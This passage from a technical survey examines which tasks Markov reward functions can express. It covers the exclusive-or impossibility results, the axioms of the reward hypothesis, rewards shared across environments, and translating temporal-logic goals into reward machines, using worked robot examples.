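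The result also requires that rewards can take infinitely many values. If they can only be 0 or 1, Abel and colleagues show that finding a reward that satisfies a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely. They prove this by encoding logic puzzles as environments. Each variable has two end states, "true" and "false", and an action that leads to either with equal probability. The designer requires this action to be worth more than 0 and less than 1, which forces exactly one of the two end states to have reward 1. Further comparisons encode the clauses of the puzzle.

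*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) shows that changing an existing reward can also be hard. The designer wants every approximately optimal deterministic policy under the new reward to avoid forbidden actions and still do well under the original reward. Finding a change that achieves this at close to the minimum cost is NP-hard.

### Tasks that no reward can express

Suppose Alice wants the robot to use each mode in exactly one of the two places, perhaps to test both on every trip. The acceptable policies are π₁₂ and π₂₁. Abel and colleagues compare this task to the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

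With the roadworks in place, both modes have the same transitions, and the four values are

V₁₁ = 2.5R(street, fast) + 7.5R(yard, fast)
V₁₂ = 2.5R(street, fast) + 7.5R(yard, quiet)
V₂₁ = 2.5R(street, quiet) + 7.5R(yard, fast)
V₂₂ = 2.5R(street, quiet) + 7.5R(yard, quiet).

Adding the middle two gives the same four terms as adding the other two, so

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

for every possible reward. If π₁₂ and π₂₁ both beat π₁₁ and π₂₂, the left side must be larger than the right, which is impossible. This rules out the looser reading of the task as well as the stricter one, on which acceptable policies must tie. The coefficients 2.5 and 7.5 make no difference, so the identity holds for any two-state environment in which both actions have the same transitions.

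If Alice accepts every policy except π₂₂, a Markov reward can satisfy the looser reading but not the stricter one. For the looser reading, a reward of 1 for fast mode and 0 for quiet mode works, because it gives π₁₁, π₂₁ and π₁₂ values of 10, 7.5 and 2.5, and π₂₂ a value of 0. Under the stricter reading, the identity forces π₂₂ to tie with the three acceptable policies.

Miura (2023) gives a geometric explanation in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*. Each policy's visitation vector is a point in space, and a reward with a threshold defines a flat boundary through that space. The convex hull of a group of policies is the set of all weighted averages of its points. A boundary can separate the good policies from the bad ones if and only if the two groups' hulls do not meet. In the exclusive-or task, the midpoint between the good policies is also the midpoint between the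 bad ones, so the hulls meet.

Miura then uses two rewards, each with a minimum. Quiet mode earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, fast mode earns 0 on both, and the minimums are 2 and −8, so the robot must spend between 2 and 8 discounted steps in quiet mode. During the roadworks, π₁₂ spends 7.5 and π₂₁ spends 2.5, so both pass, while π₁₁ spends 0 and π₂₂ spends 10, so both fail. Miura proves that enough rewards of this kind can separate any good deterministic policies from any bad ones, provided that no good policy has the same visitation vector as a bad one. The separation may not hold for randomised policies, though. A robot that tosses a coin at every step to choose its mode spends 5 discounted steps in quiet mode and passes, although it doesn't do what Alice wants.

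When the roadworks end, the two modes have different transitions and the identity no longer holds. The difference between its two sides is 1.5[R(yard, quiet) − R(yard, fast)], which can be positive. The task is still impossible, because quiet mode would have to earn more than fast mode in the yard for π₁₂ to beat π₁₁, and less for π₂₁ to beat π₂₂.

Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward can express the exclusive-or task, even if the designer can also choose either the transition function or the discount factor.

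The main negative result (Theorem 4.1) is that, for each of the three kinds of task, there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward expresses. The proof uses the exclusive-or task. A set of acceptable policies is a special case of a policy ordering, so one example covers both. For trajectories, Alice ranks the two-step runs that use each mode once above those that use the same mode twice. The returns of these runs satisfy the same kind of identity, so no reward produces this ranking.

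*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the theorem more strongly, claiming that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. This is false in trivial cases, such as an environment with one state and two actions, where a reward can favour either action or make them tie. But it is true whenever there are at least two states and two actions, because any two policies that differ in exactly two states then form an inexpressible set. If one of them never reaches some state, changing its action there produces an unacceptable policy with the same value. If both reach every state and both beat all the other policies, then changing the action in a single state improves neither, so both are optimal. Their mixtures are then also optimal, although they are unacceptable.

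Abel and colleagues hoped for a general account of which tasks a Markov reward cannot express. According to Abel and Ho, Bowling and colleagues (2023) later provided one for agents whose policies can depend on history. Under Bowling and colleagues' assumptions about what it means to prefer a policy, a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of expected utility and a fifth axiom about discounting. Miura suggests that tasks like exclusive-or violate one of the four, independence, which requires that replacing one outcome in a gamble with a better one improves the gamble. Alice prefers π₁₂ to π₁₁ and π₂₁ to π₂₂, so by independence she should prefer a coin toss between π₁₂ and π₂₁ to one between π₁₁ and π₂₂. But during the roadworks, both tosses give the same expected visits to every state and action, so they have equal value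 under every Markov reward.

### What the experiments add

To measure how often no Markov reward can express a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues generated small environments and random sets of policies, then ran their algorithm on them. Each data point used 200 random sets. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a fixed, randomly chosen transition function, and each set contained two policies. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the size of the set, the randomness of the transitions, and the spread of the set, which is roughly the number of states where its policies disagree.

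In nearly all cases, rewards could not express some of the sets. They could express more sets on the looser reading than on the stricter one, as the theory predicts. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets got larger. It also fell as they became more spread out, which Abel and colleagues consider the most striking trend. They warn that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

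On the stricter reading, spread affects expressibility because mixtures of optimal policies are also optimal. A set of two policies can be expressible only if they differ in exactly one state, because otherwise some of their mixtures fall outside the set. With four states and three actions, only 8 of the 80 other policies differ from a given policy in exactly one state, so at most one in ten uniformly random pairs is expressible, whatever the transition function. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about practical tasks, because designers rarely choose acceptable policies at random. A task such as "be quiet in the yard" automatically accepts every combination of the allowed actions.

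A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the algorithm built. The environment was a standard 4×3 grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, with a wall, a goal cell and a fire cell. With probability 0.35, the agent slips and moves at right angles to the direction it chose. The two acceptable policies are extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent chooses a safe direction at right angles to the one that makes progress, and relies on slips to move forward.

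Abel and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. They compared the constructed reward with the usual one, which gives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for reaching the fire. They averaged the results over 50 runs, each with 250 episodes of 10 steps. Agents trained with the constructed reward quickly learned one of the acceptable policies, while those trained with the usual reward ended up slightly further from the acceptable policies because that reward makes different behaviour optimal.

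The constructed reward had an advantage because the score measured similarity to the policies that the designer had used to build that reward. Abel and colleagues point out that the two rewards convey different objectives and that neither is necessarily better. The experiment does show that an ordinary learning algorithm can recover the intended behaviour from the reward that the linear program produces.

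Such numbers are hard to find by chance. Sowerby and colleagues tried about 10 million random rewards on a version of the same grid with a slip probability of 0.2, giving each state a reward between −1 and 1. Only about 5,000 of them (0.05 per cent) made the target policy optimal, and even these differed greatly in how quickly Q-learning found the policy. The designer's own numbers can sometimes be improved. The original reward of −0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for the lava (their version of the fire) led to 83,666 correct actions in 100,000 steps. Their linear program produced values of about −0.02, 0.61 and −1, which led to 88,364.

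## When can one reward function serve several environments?

A designer often has to write a reward function before seeing the environment, or use the same one in many environments. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) compare this to programming, with the environment as the input, the reward function as the program and the policy as the output. We would like the same program to work on every input, but they use a small example to show that the reward values often have to change when the environment does.

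### One penalty for every slip probability

A robot starts in s₀ and has two actions. Action a₁ takes it through a bad state b₁ for one step and then to the goal g. Action a₂ takes it to a harmless state s₁ with probability 1 − p, and from there to the goal. With probability p, a₂ instead takes it to another bad state, b₂, where it stays forever.

The task is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. That probability is 0 for a₁ and 1 − p for a₂, so the robot should choose a₂ whenever p is below 1.

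Littman and colleagues try to convey this with a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a reward of −r for each step in a bad state. Under a₁, the robot loses r on the first step and gains 1 on the second:

V(a₁) = −r + 0.8

Under a₂, it gains 1 on the second step with probability 1 − p. If it slips, it loses r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5r:

V(a₂) = 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr

Subtracting one from the other, a₂ wins only if

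r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

| Slip probability p | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ | a₂ wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 − r | 0.72 − 0.5r | r > 0.16 |
| 0.15 | 0.8 − r | 0.68 − 0.75r | r > 0.48 |
| 0.19 | 0.8 − r | 0.648 − 0.95r | r > 3.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 − r | 0.64 − r | never |
| 0.3 | 0.8 − r | 0.56 − 1.5r | never, for positive r |

Every slip probability below 0.2 has a penalty that works, but no single penalty works for all of them. A penalty of 4 is enough up to about p = 0.192 and a penalty of 100 up to about 0.1997, and no finite penalty gets all the way to 0.2. For a finite list of slip probabilities the designer can simply take the largest bound, so any r above 3.04 covers 0.1, 0.15 and 0.19 together. (Removing the goal reward would cover everything below 0.2 at once, but then a robot that could also stand still would have no reason to move.)

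When p ≥ 0.2, no positive penalty works even in one known environment, because a discounted return counts visits to bad states, while the task depends only on whether there are any. Under a₁ the robot visits a bad state exactly once, while under a₂ the expected discounted number of visits is 5p, which reaches 1 at p = 0.2. Littman and colleagues point out that r < −0.48 does technically work at p = 0.3. But a negative r rewards the robot for being in bad states, and a₂ then has the higher return because a slip traps the robot in one.

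Changing the discount factor changes the limit on p but does not remove it. For a general γ, the condition becomes r(1 − p/(1 − γ)) > γp. A positive r can satisfy this only if p is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.6, for example, r = 1 makes the robot choose correctly at p = 0.3, but no penalty does so at p = 0.4.

The robot's choice of a₁ at p = 0.3 is sensible if each minute in a bad state costs a firm money and each delivery earns it some. The firm accepts one certain minute of cost to avoid a 30 per cent chance of endless cost, and the same reward is right in every environment. Littman and colleagues think that rewards work best when all outcomes share a unit such as time, money or energy. The problem here comes from using a penalty per visit to represent a task that doesn't define one.

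### Rewarding the action or the step

One objection is that the designer could reward a₂ directly. A reward of 1 for choosing a₂ in s₀, and 0 for everything else, makes a₂ the better action for every p. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that a reward like this works for any single deterministic policy.

As in the two buildings, the action reward fails when the actions' effects are swapped. If a₁ leads to s₁ or the slip and a₂ leads through b₁, a robot with the action reward still chooses a₂ and passes through a bad state every time. With p = 0.1 and r = 1, the reward based on states favours the right action in both environments, a₂ in the original and a₁ in the swapped one.

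A better attempt is to give a reward of 1 for the step from s₁ to g and 0 for every other step. This also works for every p, and it still works after the swap, because the robot only takes that step if it has avoided the bad states. It fails if b₁ leads to s₁ instead of directly to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.8 and p = 0.3, a₁ is then worth 0.8² = 0.64 and a₂ is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The robot passes through s₁ on both routes, and a Markov reward can't depend on how it got there. To fix this, Littman and colleagues propose a temporal logic whose operators expire at random. It adds a memory of whether the robot has already visited a bad state.

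### Searching a list of environments

If the designer can list the possible environments, and they all have the same states and actions, an algorithm can find one reward that expresses the task in all of them or determine that none exists. Abel and colleagues prove (Proposition 4.6) that this takes polynomial time for a finite set of environments. The algorithm constructs the linear constraints it would use for each environment alone, then solves them all together.

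Alice's task of being quiet in the yard had two equally good solutions, one of which relied on quiet mode being slower in the street. Now add a second environment, in which quiet mode also reaches the yard in one step. The acceptable policies must tie in both environments, which requires

R(street, fast) + 9R(yard, quiet) = 2.5R(street, quiet) + 7.5R(yard, quiet)
R(street, fast) = R(street, quiet).

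Together, these equations imply that both street rewards equal R(yard, quiet). With rewards between −1 and 1, the only solution with the largest margin assigns −1 to fast mode in the yard and 1 to everything else. The reward that depended on the exact speeds is no longer a solution. The algorithm guarantees success only in the two listed environments, but this new reward also works at any other speeds, as long as the robot can reach the yard in either mode.

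The method needs a finite list of environments and the transition probabilities of each. The slip example shows why the list must be finite. If only the size of the penalty can be chosen, every finite list of slip probabilities below 0.2 has a common solution, but the whole range does not.

### A task with no common reward

Abel and colleagues also prove (Theorem 4.7) that a task can have a suitable reward in each environment separately but no single reward that suits them all. Their proof, in the paper's appendix, uses three states and two actions. From s₀, either action leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. From s₁ or s₂ in environment X, a₁ keeps the robot in place and a₂ moves it to the other of the two. Environment Y swaps these two effects. Alice accepts the policies that choose a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂, whatever they do in s₀.

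In X, these policies take the robot to s₁ and keep it there. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 in s₁ and −1 in s₂ makes them the best policies, with a value of 18.05 from the start. In Y, the same policies take the robot to s₂ and keep it there, so the same reward gives them a value of −18.05, the lowest of any policy. Alice can reverse the signs to suit Y, but a reward that depends only on the state can't make s₁ better than s₂ in one environment and worse in the other.

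Abel and colleagues' counterexample only covers rewards that depend on the state alone, so it doesn't fully support their interpretation of the theorem, which is that Alice must know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit. A reward of 1 for choosing a₁ in s₁ or a₂ in s₂, and 0 otherwise, makes Alice's policies optimal in both environments. Abel and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and say they suspect similar cases exist for rewards on actions and transitions.

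The street and yard example shows that the claim holds for orderings of policies. As before, let π₁₂ be the policy that uses fast mode in the street and quiet mode in the yard, and similarly for the others. Suppose Alice prefers π₁₂ to π₂₂ and π₂₁ to π₁₁, and has no view about other pairs. In the original environment, where fast mode is faster, a reward of 1 for quiet mode in the yard, −1 for fast mode in the yard and 0 in the street produces both preferences, since 9 > 7.5 and −7.5 > −9. If the two modes exchange speeds, reversing the signs of the yard rewards produces both preferences, since −7.5 > −9 and 9 > 7.5.

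No reward works in both. If it did, the sum (V₁₂ − V₂₂) + (V₂₁ − V₁₁) would have to be positive in each environment. In this sum the street rewards cancel, leaving

- 1.5[R(yard, quiet) − R(yard, fast)] in the original environment
- 1.5[R(yard, fast) − R(yard, quiet)] with the speeds exchanged.

These can't both be positive. Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't help, because the street rewards still cancel within each environment and a robot in the yard always stays there.

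Both counterexamples keep the ranking of policies fixed while changing the effects of the actions. We might hope for better results if Alice states her preferences over what happens rather than over policies.

### Preferences over histories

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (conference version 2023). Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. They want to identify the conditions under which it holds.

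They describe what happens as a finite history o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, … of observations and actions. If the robot can see the state, each observation is the state. They call each observation-action pair a transition t. Alice's task is a preference between probability distributions over histories, including histories that may be impossible in a particular environment.

This definition doesn't depend on the environment, which only determines which distributions a policy can produce. So if one reward matches Alice's preferences over all distributions, it matches them under all dynamics, which is the quantifier order ∃ψ ∀T. But Alice then needs preferences over all distributions over histories, including those the robot may never encounter.

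A reward of this kind exists if and only if her preference obeys five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two distributions A and B, Alice prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when Alice mixes each of them with the same third distribution C in the same proportion, and the converse also holds.
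- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting a transition t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee that each history h has a utility u(h) such that Alice always prefers the distribution with the higher expected utility. However, u might assign unrelated numbers to different histories. The reward for a step would then be the change in utility it causes, and computing this could require the entire past.

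The fifth axiom removes the dependence on the past. "The difference between A and B" sounds as if it already assumes utilities, but Bowling and colleagues express the axiom with preferences alone. Write t·A for the transition t followed by a history drawn from A. Alice must be indifferent between these two gambles:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

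If γ(t) = 1, for example, both gambles are fair coin tosses. Alice will get A or B either way, and she doesn't mind which of them would come after t.

Setting the expected utilities of the two gambles equal gives

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).

Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and define r(t) as the utility of t alone. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

Applying this repeatedly to a history t₁, t₂, t₃, … gives

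u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

So r is a Markov reward, and u is its discounted sum. Alice's preference determines r up to a positive factor. Conversely, any r and γ of this form produce a preference that satisfies all five axioms.

The discount can differ from one transition to the next, unlike the fixed γ in the slip example. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a constant discount of 1 gives the plain sum of rewards. If the discount is 0 at some transition, later rewards don't count, as if the run had ended there.

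*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) introduced transition-based discounting partly because specifications often mix up an environment's dynamics with the objective. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) then justified a slightly more general form of discounting. Its seven axioms for sequences of decisions lead to a discount that depends on the state and action and may exceed 1 at some steps, provided that discounting prevails in the long run.

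### Which axiom does the slip task violate?

The slip task breaks none of the axioms, even though the rewards in the table failed badly.

Give a history utility 1 if it reaches the goal before any bad state, and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a distribution is then its probability of success, so the first four axioms hold. For the fifth, there are three kinds of transition to check:

| Transition in | Effect on what follows | r(t) | γ(t) |
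|---|---|---|---|
| A bad state | The task has failed, whatever happens next | 0 | 0 |
| The goal | The task has succeeded, whatever happens next | 1 | 0 |
| Any other state | None | 0 | 1 |

Each row satisfies u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), so the fifth axiom holds too. In the original environment, a₁ is worth 0 and a₂ is worth 1 − p, for every p. No entry in the table depends on p or on how the graph is connected.

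No reward function can represent this preference over histories if the discount factor is the same for all transitions. After a bad state the discount has to be 0, because a later success must not count. After a harmless state it has to be 1, because the chance of success is unaffected.

The table compares the four signals in the three versions of the graph. Each entry gives the slip probabilities below 1 for which the robot chooses correctly.

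| Signal | Original graph | Effects of a₁ and a₂ swapped | b₁ leads to s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, −r in bad states, discount 0.8 | Below 0.2, if r is large enough | Below 0.2, if r is large enough | Below 0.2 |
| 1 for choosing a₂ in s₀ | All | None | All |
| 1 for the step from s₁ to g, discount 0.8 | All | All | Below 0.2 |
| 1 at the goal, discount 0 in bad states and at the goal, 1 elsewhere | All | All | All |

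The last signal works because the product of its discounts depends on where the robot has been. The product is 1 until the robot enters a bad state or the goal, and 0 from then on. The reward r(t) is Markov, but its weight in the total depends on the past. When the designer and the learner are different, as Alice and Bob are, Bowling and colleagues have the designer multiply each reward by the earlier discounts before sending it, so that the learner only has to add up the rewards. Bob then receives 1 at the goal if he has avoided bad states and 0 if he hasn't. In practice, a designer can get the same effect by ending the run as soon as the robot enters a bad state.

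The preference rule that Bowling and colleagues use differs in one small way from the task as Littman and colleagues state it, because it breaks some ties in favour of speed. Under this rule, Alice prefers one policy to another if she prefers its distribution over histories of length n for every n from some point on. For example, the roadside robot that crosses at once succeeds with probability 0.8. A robot that instead crosses with probability 0.1 at each step, and otherwise waits, has succeeded after n steps with probability 0.8(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is below 0.8 for every n. The rule therefore ranks crossing at once higher, even though both robots eventually succeed with probability 0.8. It never ranks a policy above one with a greater chance of eventual success.

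The slip task also shows that two versions of the theory differ. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace temporal γ-indifference with an axiom called memorylessness: Alice prefers one continuation to another after a given past exactly when she prefers it without that past. Their theorem gives each transition a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The slip task needs a multiplier of 0, because reaching the goal from s₁ is better than not reaching it, but after a visit to b₁ the two are equally bad. Bowling and colleagues state that memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference if γ(t) can be any nonnegative number (Theorem 6.1). Their proof assumes that γ(t) is above 0, and the slip task shows that the equivalence fails without that assumption.

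Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider only the trajectories that are possible in a given environment, and they note that the probabilities matter only in determining which trajectories those are. This explains why the reward for the step from s₁ to g worked so well. In the original graph, no route leads from a bad state to s₁, so memorylessness holds. So does their stronger axiom, additivity, under which a continuation adds the same utility whatever came before. Additivity yields a plain sum of rewards, and one such reward function serves every p strictly between 0 and 1. If b₁ can lead to s₁, memorylessness fails, and one reward function is no longer guaranteed to serve every p. A designer who knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, can use this version of the result.

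Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers r and γ by asking Alice to compare short histories. Its running time depends only on the number of observations and actions, and it needs no information about the environment. It uses only histories in which a single transition occurs once or twice in a row, which isn't enough for the slip task. Bad and harmless transitions both have utility 0 in these histories, so the comparisons can't show that the bad one has discount 0 and the harmless one has discount 1. Asking Alice about each transition followed by the goal would distinguish them, since the utility is then 0 for the bad transition and 1 for the harmless one.

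### Going back to a fixed discount

Many learning algorithms are designed for a fixed discount factor. Pitis shows that, for preferences satisfying his axioms, there is a unique decision process with a fixed discount below 1 whose optimal values equal the true utility of the optimal policy. The values of other policies can be wrong, and he gives a measure of the error.

This doesn't give the designer a reward that works in every environment, as the slip graph shows. Suppose we lower the discount after harmless states from 1 to 0.8 and want to keep the optimal values the same. The new discount removes a fifth of the value of the state where a step ends, so the reward for the step has to add it back. For a step from a harmless state to s′, the reward becomes 0.2 times the best probability of success from s′. That probability depends on the dynamics, so the fixed-discount reward has to be worked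 out separately for each environment, whereas the rewards with variable discounts were the same for all of them.

### Preferences without a universal reward

Some tasks break the axioms. The exclusive-or task, in which the robot should use each of two modes in exactly one of two places, satisfies the first four if Alice gives utility 1 to the runs she likes and 0 to those she doesn't. Bowling and colleagues show that it breaks the fifth, under which starting two continuations with the same transition can shrink or remove the difference between them but can't reverse it. Alice prefers quiet mode in the yard if the robot used fast mode in the street, and fast mode in the yard if it used quiet mode in the street. Adding the earlier choice of mode to the state solves the problem.

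A constraint on an average breaks independence. Suppose a robot should make as many deliveries as possible, provided that its expected safety score is at least 0. It can have a careful day (one delivery, safety 0), a reckless day (three deliveries, safety −1) or an idle day (no deliveries, safety 1). The careful day is better than the reckless day, which violates the constraint. But a coin toss between the reckless and idle days meets the constraint, with an expected safety score of 0, and gives 1.5 deliveries on average, while a coin toss between the careful and idle days gives only 0.5. Mixing each option with the same idle day reverses the preference. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a constraint breaks continuity.

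Strict priorities also violate continuity. If no number of deliveries could justify any chance of the ditch, then no mixture of a good day and the ditch is exactly as good as an ordinary day. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for decision processes with this lexicographic ordering, where a lower priority matters only if the higher ones are tied.

Completeness excludes a different group of tasks, those in which Alice can't compare two outcomes at all. This is not the same as finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. The partial orderings of Abel and colleagues don't have this restriction.

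Aversion to risk is harder to classify. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the robot receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Alice wants a high average total but penalises its variance. If the penalty is large enough, the robot should choose the opposite of what it just received, so its choice depends on the past. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the earlier reward to the state. This helps the robot choose correctly in this environment, but a variance penalty also violates independence. If Alice subtracts three times the variance from the average, she prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0. Mixing each with an equal chance of 0 reverses her preference, because the gamble on 1 scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25 while the certain 0 still scores 0. No utility function over histories represents such a preference,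 so no reward works under all dynamics, however much memory is added to the state.

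## Can temporal logic be turned into rewards without knowing the dynamics?

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can turn the formula ◇goal into a Markov reward by finding an optimal stationary deterministic policy for the formula and penalising departures from that policy. Without the probabilities, the designer needs an optimality-preserving translation, which produces rewards whose optimal policies are also optimal for the formula, whatever the dynamics are. Whether such a translation exists depends on how the rewards are added up, whether they can depend on the past, and what the designer knows besides the formula.

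### Discounting and the late ferry

Suppose a robot has to cross a river. It can jump, which takes it across at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in the water permanently. Or it can walk to a jetty and wait for a ferry, which always takes it across once it comes. At each step, the ferry fails to come with probability q. If q is below 1, the ferry eventually comes with probability 1, so the robot should wait.

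Let the reward be 1 on arrival. Jumping is worth 0.9, and waiting is worth

γ(1 − q) + γ²q(1 − q) + γ³q²(1 − q) + … = γ(1 − q)/(1 − γq).

| q | Average wait for the ferry | Value of waiting, γ = 0.99 | Value of waiting, γ = 0.999 | Waiting wins if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.98 | 0.998 | γ > 0.947 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.50 | 0.91 | γ > 0.9989 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.09 | 0.50 | γ > 0.99989 |

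Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 corrects the robot's choice at q = 0.99 but not at q = 0.999. Some discount factor works for each q below 1, but no single one works for all of them. The designer could reward choosing the ferry directly, but that reward would be wrong at q = 1, when the ferry never comes.

Alur and colleagues prove that no other discounted reward does better (Theorem 1). Their proof uses essentially this environment but also varies p, the jump's probability of success. Suppose some reward, with values between 0 and 1, worked for every p and q. At p = q = 1 the jump always succeeds and the ferry never comes, so jumping must have the higher return, by some amount ε. Choose t large enough that the discounted rewards after step t total at most ε/2. If q is slightly below 1, the ferry almost certainly stays away for the first t steps, so the return from waiting can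 rise by only a little more than ε/2. If p is also slightly below 1, the return from jumping hardly falls, so jumping still has the higher return. But the robot should now wait, because the ferry is certain to come eventually and the jump can fail.

The proof allows the reward to depend on the past in any way, so the theorem covers reward machines and even rewards with unlimited memory. It does require the rewards to be bounded. A reward of 1/γᵗ for arriving at step t would cancel the discount, making each policy's value its probability of arriving, but that reward grows without limit. A reward machine can't produce it because it has only finitely many rewards. The theorem also requires discount factors below 1, so it doesn't conflict with the signal that solved the slip example, where the discount was 1 until the run was decided.

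Safety formulas such as □¬water, "never fall in the water", have the same problem in reverse. Suppose a robot must stand on one of two ledges. The first collapses at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise holds forever. The second collapses with probability 0.001 at each step, so it is certain to collapse eventually. With a penalty of 1 for falling and γ = 0.99, the first ledge is worth −0.1 and the second is worth about −0.09 if the robot takes a step to reach it, so the robot chooses the second.

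### Averages and memory

The limit average ignores finite delays, so it suits these formulas better. Alur and colleagues give a reward machine with two states for reachability (Theorem 2). The machine stays in its first state, with reward 0, until the robot reaches the goal, then moves to its second state and gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the robot does next. A run that reaches the goal has a limit average of 1, and any other run has 0, so the expected limit average equals the probability of reaching the goal. Jumping scores 0.9, and waiting scores 1 for every q below 1 and 0 at q = 1. For safety, the machine gives 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 from then on.

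Every policy's score equals its probability of success, so these machines preserve the whole ordering of policies, which is more than the definition requires. They are also abstract reward machines, because they take only labels as input.

The memory is essential, as it was for the petrol station. Suppose two routes end in the same parking bay, where the robot stays, and the task is to take the route that passes a post box. Both routes have the same limit average under any Markov reward.

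Formulas about infinite repetition are harder to turn into rewards. For example, □◇delivery requires a delivery robot to make deliveries infinitely often, with no minimum rate. From its depot, the robot can try to cross to a market. With probability 0.9 it gets there and then makes a delivery at every step; otherwise it ends up in a ditch. It can instead travel round a circuit of m steps and make one delivery per lap, which is certain to satisfy the formula.

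A label-only machine that gives 1 for each delivery scores the market at 0.9 and the circuit at 1/m, so the robot crosses. A machine with more memory could give 1 at each delivery and at each of the nine steps after it. Any circuit of up to 10 steps then scores 1, but a circuit of 12 steps scores 10/12, or 0.83, so the robot crosses again.

Alur and colleagues show that every label-only machine has such a limit (Theorem 3):

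- Feed the machine deliveries only, or no deliveries at all, and it eventually repeats a cycle of states. Every cycle on deliveries must have a higher average reward than every cycle without them, because otherwise the robot would choose wrongly in some simple environment. The machine has finitely many cycles, so the gap is at least some ε.
- The machine eventually enters a group of states that it cannot leave. In that group, pick a state on a cycle without deliveries. After one delivery, some sequence of labels brings the machine back to the same state.
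- Now build a circuit that repeats the cycle without deliveries many times, makes one delivery and returns. The more repetitions there are, the closer its average comes to that of making no deliveries.
- Offer the robot a choice between this circuit and a gamble on endless deliveries with a probability just below 1. The gamble has the higher average, but the circuit is the only choice that satisfies the formula for certain.

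### Recording the transitions

A machine that can read states and actions has more information. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues first show that a Markov reward is still not enough. In their petrol station example, a Markov reward fails even in one known environment. In a second example, which is much like the following one, it fails only when the dynamics can vary.

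In a variant of this example, the robot waits at the depot instead of driving the circuit. At each step of waiting, an order arrives with probability 1 − q, and the robot then takes one step to deliver it and return. If q is below 1, waiting satisfies □◇delivery with probability 1, compared with 0.9 for crossing. With a reward of 1 per delivery and q = 0.99, waiting has a limit average of about 0.01, because each delivery takes 101 steps on average, including the wait. Raising the reward for depot deliveries to 100 brings the average to 0.99, which is enough to make waiting the better choice, but at q = 0.999 it falls back to 0.1. Rewarding the waiting itself doesn't solve the problem. If crossing always succeeds and orders never come, the robot should cross, so a step at the market must earn more than a step spent waiting. When q is close enough to 1, the robot spends nearly all of its steps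 at the depot waiting, so crossing has the higher average even when it is slightly risky.

The reward machine of Le and colleagues avoids this by rewarding the robot for being in a situation where deliveries will continue, however rarely.

A deterministic Rabin automaton changes state as it reads the labels of a run. It has a list of pairs of state sets, and it accepts the run if, for at least one pair, it visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. For □◇delivery, two states are enough, "just delivered" and "not just delivered", and the automaton accepts if it visits the first infinitely often.

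The designer forms the product by pairing each environment state with each automaton state. For example, (depot, just delivered) is one state of the product.

An **end component** is a set of product states, with some actions for each, in which the robot can stay forever and reach any state from any other. It is accepting if it meets the automaton's condition. With probability 1, a run eventually stays in some end component and keeps visiting all its states. The automaton accepts the run only if that component is accepting.

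Suppose the robot can also rest at the depot and take no orders. Waiting and resting both belong to one large accepting end component. If every step in that component earned a reward of 1, a robot that rested forever would earn full reward without making a delivery. Le and colleagues therefore use simple components, which allow exactly one action in each state, and prove that every accepting component contains a simple accepting one. In the simple component at the depot, the prescribed action is to wait.

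If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the reward machine only has to follow the automaton and check the robot's actions. It gives a reward of 1 for each step in a chosen simple component. If the robot doesn't take the prescribed action in such a component, the reward is 0 for the rest of the run. The machine needs one more state than the automaton.

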